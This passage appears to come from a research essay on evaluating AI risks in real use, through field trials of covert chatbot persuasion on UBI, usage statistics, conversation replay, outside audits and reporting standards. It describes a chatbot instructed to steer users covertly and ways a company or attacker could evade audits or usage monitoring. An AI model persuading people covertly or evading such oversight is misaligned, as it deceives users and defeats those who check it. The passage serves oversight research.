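If the researchers had given the new features to a random half of the covert group, exposure would have differed between the halves by about 20 percentage points. Judging by the precision of their main result, the standard error of the effect per person reached would have been about 0.13 SD, nearly twice the complier effect they estimated (0.068 SD). Detecting a 0.068 SD effect with 80% power would take about 35,000 people in the covert group alone, where only 1,154 completed the final survey.

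The economics story might also have changed people's views of UBI on its own. To separate its effect from the chatbot's, researchers would have to randomly assign who gets the story among people using the unmodified chatbot too.

Encouraging people to use a model, for example by offering a free subscription, is of little use for studying weapons risks. Researchers can learn little about someone planning an attack from a student who accepts the offer, and they should not encourage an actual attacker.

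### Phased releases and natural experiments

Companies often release a product to some users before others. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a cheap opportunity for research, because companies would phase the release anyway. Researchers need to know when each group got access and measure the same outcome in every group. They can then compare the groups to estimate the effect of making the product available to people who can ignore it.

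In a phased release, early and late users may be similar if the company sets the order at random or based on server capacity. If paying customers go first, comparing the two groups mixes the effect of access with differences between customers. A phased release also can't show much about serious attacks, which are rare and may have victims far from where the attacker got access.

*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* has already used election dates as a natural experiment on exposure, comparing eight states with primary elections in May 2026 to 22 with later ones. Between April and May, the share of Claude conversations mainly about politics rose from about 0.4% to 0.5% in the eight states and hardly changed in the others. The paper estimates that a primary raised this share by about 20%. Of 210 topics, only two grew more in the states with May primaries, so chance is an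 unlikely explanation. The estimate may be too low because Google searches about the primaries had already risen in those states in April.

The November election had a much larger effect. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting in one week of September, and over 5% were on Election Day, about six weeks later. An evaluator who used the September figure would have underestimated Election Day exposure about tenfold, when an argument's effect has the least time to fade before people vote.

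Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. A question about registration may give a chatbot little chance to persuade. But Anthropic also found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures. Voters probably have weaker opinions about these contests, so a biased chatbot might have more influence there than in a race for governor.

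### Usage statistics from AI companies

Anthropic's own figures come from Anthropic Insights, a tool formerly called Clio that lets researchers study conversations without reading them. A researcher writes a question, Claude answers it for each conversation, and the tool reports how many fall into each category. To protect privacy, it drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts.

These statistics can replace guesses about how often a subject comes up, but they don't measure the share of people who raise it. Members of the covert group in the UBI trial averaged about 65 conversations over eight weeks. If 0.51% of conversations concern elections and every user is equally likely to raise the subject, about 28% of people with that many conversations would raise it at least once. If a few enthusiasts account for most of these conversations, the share would be much lower. Companies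 could resolve this uncertainty by also publishing the share of users who raise each subject.

Definitions can matter even more. Anthropic counted 5.75% of US conversations in September as touching on politics, public policy or social issues. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* gives about 0.5% for the spring, counting only conversations mainly about politics. Most of this elevenfold difference probably comes from the definition, though the periods also differ. The broader measure is more relevant to how often a chatbot would have a chance to make a passing remark, and the narrower one to how often it could make a long argument about a candidate.

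Rare behaviour is harder to measure. In the September analysis of 250,000 conversations, Anthropic classified about 0.01% (roughly 25) as asking whom or what to vote for and about 0.002% (roughly five) as breaking its election rules. With only five cases, the 95% confidence interval for the violation rate is roughly 0.0006% to 0.005%, even if Claude classified every conversation correctly.

Outside researchers also need to be able to study their own questions. In spring 2026, Anthropic (2026) let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR design studies of Claude usage, each covering roughly 250,000 conversations. The company could review results for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and anything that might help people break its rules, but could not otherwise block inconvenient findings. It describes the process as slow and resource-intensive.

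The results also depended on how researchers worded their questions. Because they could not read the Claude conversations, they tested the wording on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. People in WildChat use AI more casually, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude data. Anthropic also altered or removed categories that described how users got around its safeguards. This affected less than 5% of the conversations in each study, but those categories would be especially useful to someone assessing the safeguards.

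One of the three studies shows how researchers can check such data against an experiment. METR had Claude estimate how long tasks would have taken without AI, and the estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of software developers. Evaluators could check classifications of persuasive conversations in a similar way, using transcripts that participants had agreed to let people read.

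### Replaying past conversations

Before exposing anyone to persuasion, evaluators can estimate how often a chatbot could raise a subject by replaying messages that people have already sent. They give the messages to a model instructed to persuade and count how often it brings up the subject. Replay costs little beyond computing, but evaluators need permission to use private conversations.

Velez and colleagues used replay to develop their instruction. With the first draft, the model raised UBI in 8 of 40 conversations when arguing for it and in 2 of 40 when arguing against it. They then used an automated method to revise the wording until the two rates were closer. When they replayed new messages with the final version, the model raised UBI about eight times as often as it later did in live use. Replay also underestimated the remaining difference between the two sides. In the first week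 of the trial, 29% of people assigned arguments for UBI had encountered the subject, compared with 16% of those assigned arguments against it.

Replay was better at predicting which participants would give the chatbot more openings, so it may be more useful for comparing users, subjects or instructions than for predicting an exposure rate. A short live pilot could help correct the predicted rate, but the eightfold error for UBI may not be the same for immigration.

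Long replays also become unrealistic. After the first reply, the person's next recorded message responds to the original chatbot, and the person might have changed the subject if the new chatbot had started arguing about welfare.

Replay can also help estimate how much a pushier chatbot would annoy its users. Velez and colleagues used a model to predict the appeal of covertly and openly persuasive replies. Open replies that raised UBI scored 0.76 SD lower than covert ones, while open replies that didn't raise it scored about the same as covert ones. The open instruction therefore seems to make replies less appealing only when the chatbot acts on it, although a model's prediction is weaker evidence than people leaving the service.

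In biology, researchers could give a new model the questions novices asked in an earlier laboratory trial and have experts check the answers. They would not need to recruit more novices to learn whether the advice had improved, but they would not learn whether novices could follow it.

### Outside audits

Velez and colleagues suggest that an outside auditor could detect covert persuasion by sending a chatbot the same questions every week and checking whether it starts giving more political answers. The auditor wouldn't need access to anyone's conversations.

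The study's covert chatbot would probably have been easy to detect. It mentioned universal basic income (UBI) in 11% of the conversations that gave it an opening, so an auditor who tried 26 such conversations would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one mention. A mention alone does not prove bias, because an ordinary chatbot may also bring up UBI. But over the eight weeks, the unmodified chatbot argued against the participant's view of UBI in only about one conversation per 100 people, compared with 121 per 100 in the covert group.

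The chatbot argued against UBI with 903 people and for it with 519, so an auditor who looked only at the average slant might still have missed the pattern because the arguments would partly have cancelled out. Auditors need accounts with different apparent political views, and they need to count how often a subject comes up as well as which side the chatbot takes. A company could also evade auditors by changing the chatbot's answers only for people with a long history on the service.

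Companies also test their own models for political bias, as Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes. Their staff can inspect instructions that outsiders cannot see, but such tests offer little protection if the company itself is trying to influence people. An outside audit can show that a chatbot is making persuasive remarks, but researchers would still need usage data and an experiment to estimate how many people read them and change their minds.

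### Expert estimates of the ratio

Evaluators can quickly and cheaply ask experts how much of a laboratory effect would remain in the field, but experts who were asked this about video advertisements disagreed widely. Their median answer was 14%, fairly close to the ratio of about 9% (0.034 ÷ 0.36) in the UBI trial. This doesn't validate the median, because the experts were judging a video and the trial compared two kinds of chatbot persuasion. An evaluator should not use a single ratio for every channel and subject.

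Experts would probably give more useful answers if researchers asked separately what share of people would be reached, how long those people would engage and how strongly they would respond. Researchers could then replace each estimate with a measurement when one became available. They could also ask experts to predict the results of several field trials and give more weight to the experts whose predictions were accurate. This is feasible for persuasion and some cybercrime, but there have been too few biological attacks to test experts' predictions about them.

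One expert told Paskov and colleagues that, before a trial starts, evaluators should ask domain specialists and decision-makers to judge how well the task represents the real activity and to record what different results would imply. This would make it harder for a company to decide after a worrying result that the task had been unrealistic.

### Recording compliance and effort

Evaluators can also learn more from trials with forced engagement by recording what participants do. The May 2026 *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends activity logs, screen recordings or similar checks on whether people used the AI they were assigned. It also recommends defining compliance precisely, for example as using the tool for more than 80% of tasks, and treating the intention-to-treat effect as the main result and the complier effect as a check.

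Another guideline covers effort, including active and idle time, the number of questions people ask the AI and how often they revise their work. Researchers should report results with and without an adjustment for time. If AI keeps a discouraged novice working for another three hours, that help is part of the risk, and adjusting for the extra time would leave some of it out of the result.

Under the guidelines, researchers also state a trial's phase, using terms from medicine. An efficacy trial tests whether something works under favourable conditions, and an effectiveness trial tests whether it works in ordinary use. Most persuasion experiments with assigned conversations are closer to efficacy trials. Labelling them that way in a paper's abstract would take little effort and might keep some readers from treating the results as evidence about ordinary use.

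The guidelines also recommend a significance threshold of 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims about AI's effects. This increases the required sample by about 70% at 80% power. The framework's developers acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following it improves research.

More realistic trials can also be harder to control. Paskov and colleagues note that people in long studies have more chances to share methods or use AI they are not supposed to have. Their experts suggested restricted laptops and an "amnesty" at the end, so that participants could admit to breaking the rules without losing pay. Developers could help by keeping the model fixed. While still planning a study, one expert noticed that what was nominally the same model had started to refuse more often.

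Readers often can't tell what a company did in a trial. One expert complained that company reports may not make clear whether participants had a day or a week. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard, developed with 23 experts, for reporting chemical and biological benchmark results. Companies would state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, which model version and safeguards they tested, how they drew out the model's best performance, and how people did on the same questions. If publishing a detail would be dangerous, they would show it to an independent body, which would provide a statement for the public report.

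STREAM grades the quality of reporting, so a poor evaluation can score well if the company describes it fully. It was also written mainly for tests without participants. Its summary checklist has no item on how many people would use a model in the way tested, or for how long. Evaluators could add these items without changing the rest of the standard.

### What these methods miss

The most serious objection to usage logs is that they miss people who hide what they are doing. An attacker can split a project into innocent-looking questions, spread them over several accounts, or run an open-weight model on a private computer. Even with a perfect classifier, a sample can miss rare misuse. If a random sample of 250,000 conversations contained no misuse, the true rate could still be as high as about 12 per million at 95% confidence, or about 12,000 in a billion conversations.

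A low rate of observed misuse is a poor reason to discount an evaluation that finds a dangerous weapons capability. Usage logs are much better evidence about mass persuasion, because a campaign on a hosted chatbot needs many conversations to have much effect. If a campaign uses an open-weight model, researchers can instead survey voters about whether they have exchanged messages with a political chatbot. The answers would understate exposure, because some people won't know they were talking to a chatbot.

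Field trials are also slow. Velez and colleagues enrolled their first participants on June 22, 2026, finished the final survey on October 1 and dated their paper November 25. Developers can release several models in five months. But the trial measured people's habits as well as the model's persuasiveness, and habits may change more slowly. Evaluators could repeat the field trial occasionally and, between trials, compare old and new models in quick assigned conversations. They could use the difference to provisionally adjust the field result, and use replay to check whether the new model also finds more openings.

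Money is less of an obstacle than it might seem. The advertised payments from random assignment onwards came to at most $56 per person, or about $177,000 for all 3,160 people. This total excludes the first month, staff, software and computing, but it is less than a tenth of the $1.9 million cost of the Active Site laboratory trial.

Consent is harder to deal with, because people cannot be fully informed about covert persuasion and remain unaware of it. Velez and colleagues told participants that they might encounter persuasive information but did not reveal the subject, and set up alerts so that staff could respond to unsafe conversations. Review boards at Yale and Columbia deemed the study exempt. This compromise is reasonable for UBI, but it would be harder to defend for medical advice, or for a real candidate just before an election, where researchers could affect people who never agreed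 to take part. Evidence on the most worrying subjects will therefore have to come partly from audits, usage data and experiments in which participants know more.

### Reporting two results

Velez and colleagues recommend that future evaluations measure how often persuasive content reaches users as well as how persuasive it is. Evaluators could go further and report two results, one at full engagement and one at the engagement seen in ordinary use. For UBI, these would be 0.36 and 0.034 SD.

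Reporting both numbers is useful only if evaluators also say what could narrow the gap between them. More exposure would not be enough here, because the covert remarks had little effect even on the people they reached. The observed result would approach 0.36 only if people raised the subject themselves, stayed on it for several turns and acted on the conversation soon afterwards. Election Day comes much closer to these conditions than an ordinary week in August, so evaluators should date the observed result and say what would justify measuring it again.

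In cyber evaluations, results under forced engagement and realistic use may be similar because an agent needs little engagement from its user. Any remaining difference would mostly come from computing budget and number of attempts, and evaluators could report success rates at several levels of each.

Biology evaluations currently have no usable result at observed engagement, because nobody observes a representative group of attackers. Evaluators should not substitute the average persistence of chatbot users. They could instead leave that result blank and report how success changes with time spent, help from colleagues and prior training.

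A company could still publicize whichever of the two results suited it. To prevent this, it should say before testing which result it will use for each decision.

Every result also needs a minimum description of the conditions under which it was obtained. The table shows what that description might look like for the two UBI treatments and the Active Site trial.

| | Covert UBI persuasion | Open UBI conversation | Active Site laboratory trial |
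|---|---|---|---|
| What was compelled | Ten conversations a week on any subject, for pay | One conversation about UBI | Set tasks and paid attendance at up to 39 sessions |
| Uptake | 44% received an argument for the assigned side | Nearly everyone who reached the conversation | Participants chose how much to use AI; average of 23 prompts a day |
| Dose | 1.2 persuasive conversations per person; median of 54 words naming UBI in each conversation that mentioned it | One conversation; median of 212 words naming UBI | Up to 156 hours of laboratory work |
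| Dropout | 19% missed the final survey | 19% missed the final survey | 16% missed the attendance requirement |
| Delay before measurement | From less than a day to eight weeks | None | None; staff assessed work during the trial |
| Target population | Users of a popular chatbot | People a campaign persuades to talk | People trying to make a weapon |
| People studied | Registered voters in three states | Registered voters in three states | Novices near Boston, mostly undergraduates |

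The trial guidelines include a template that would put much of this into the main claim. For the covert treatment, the claim would read roughly: among paid volunteers from three states, assignment to a covertly persuasive chatbot moved attitudes to UBI by 0.034 SD (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.069) over eight weeks, compared with an unmodified chatbot, and applying the result to other subjects requires more evidence.
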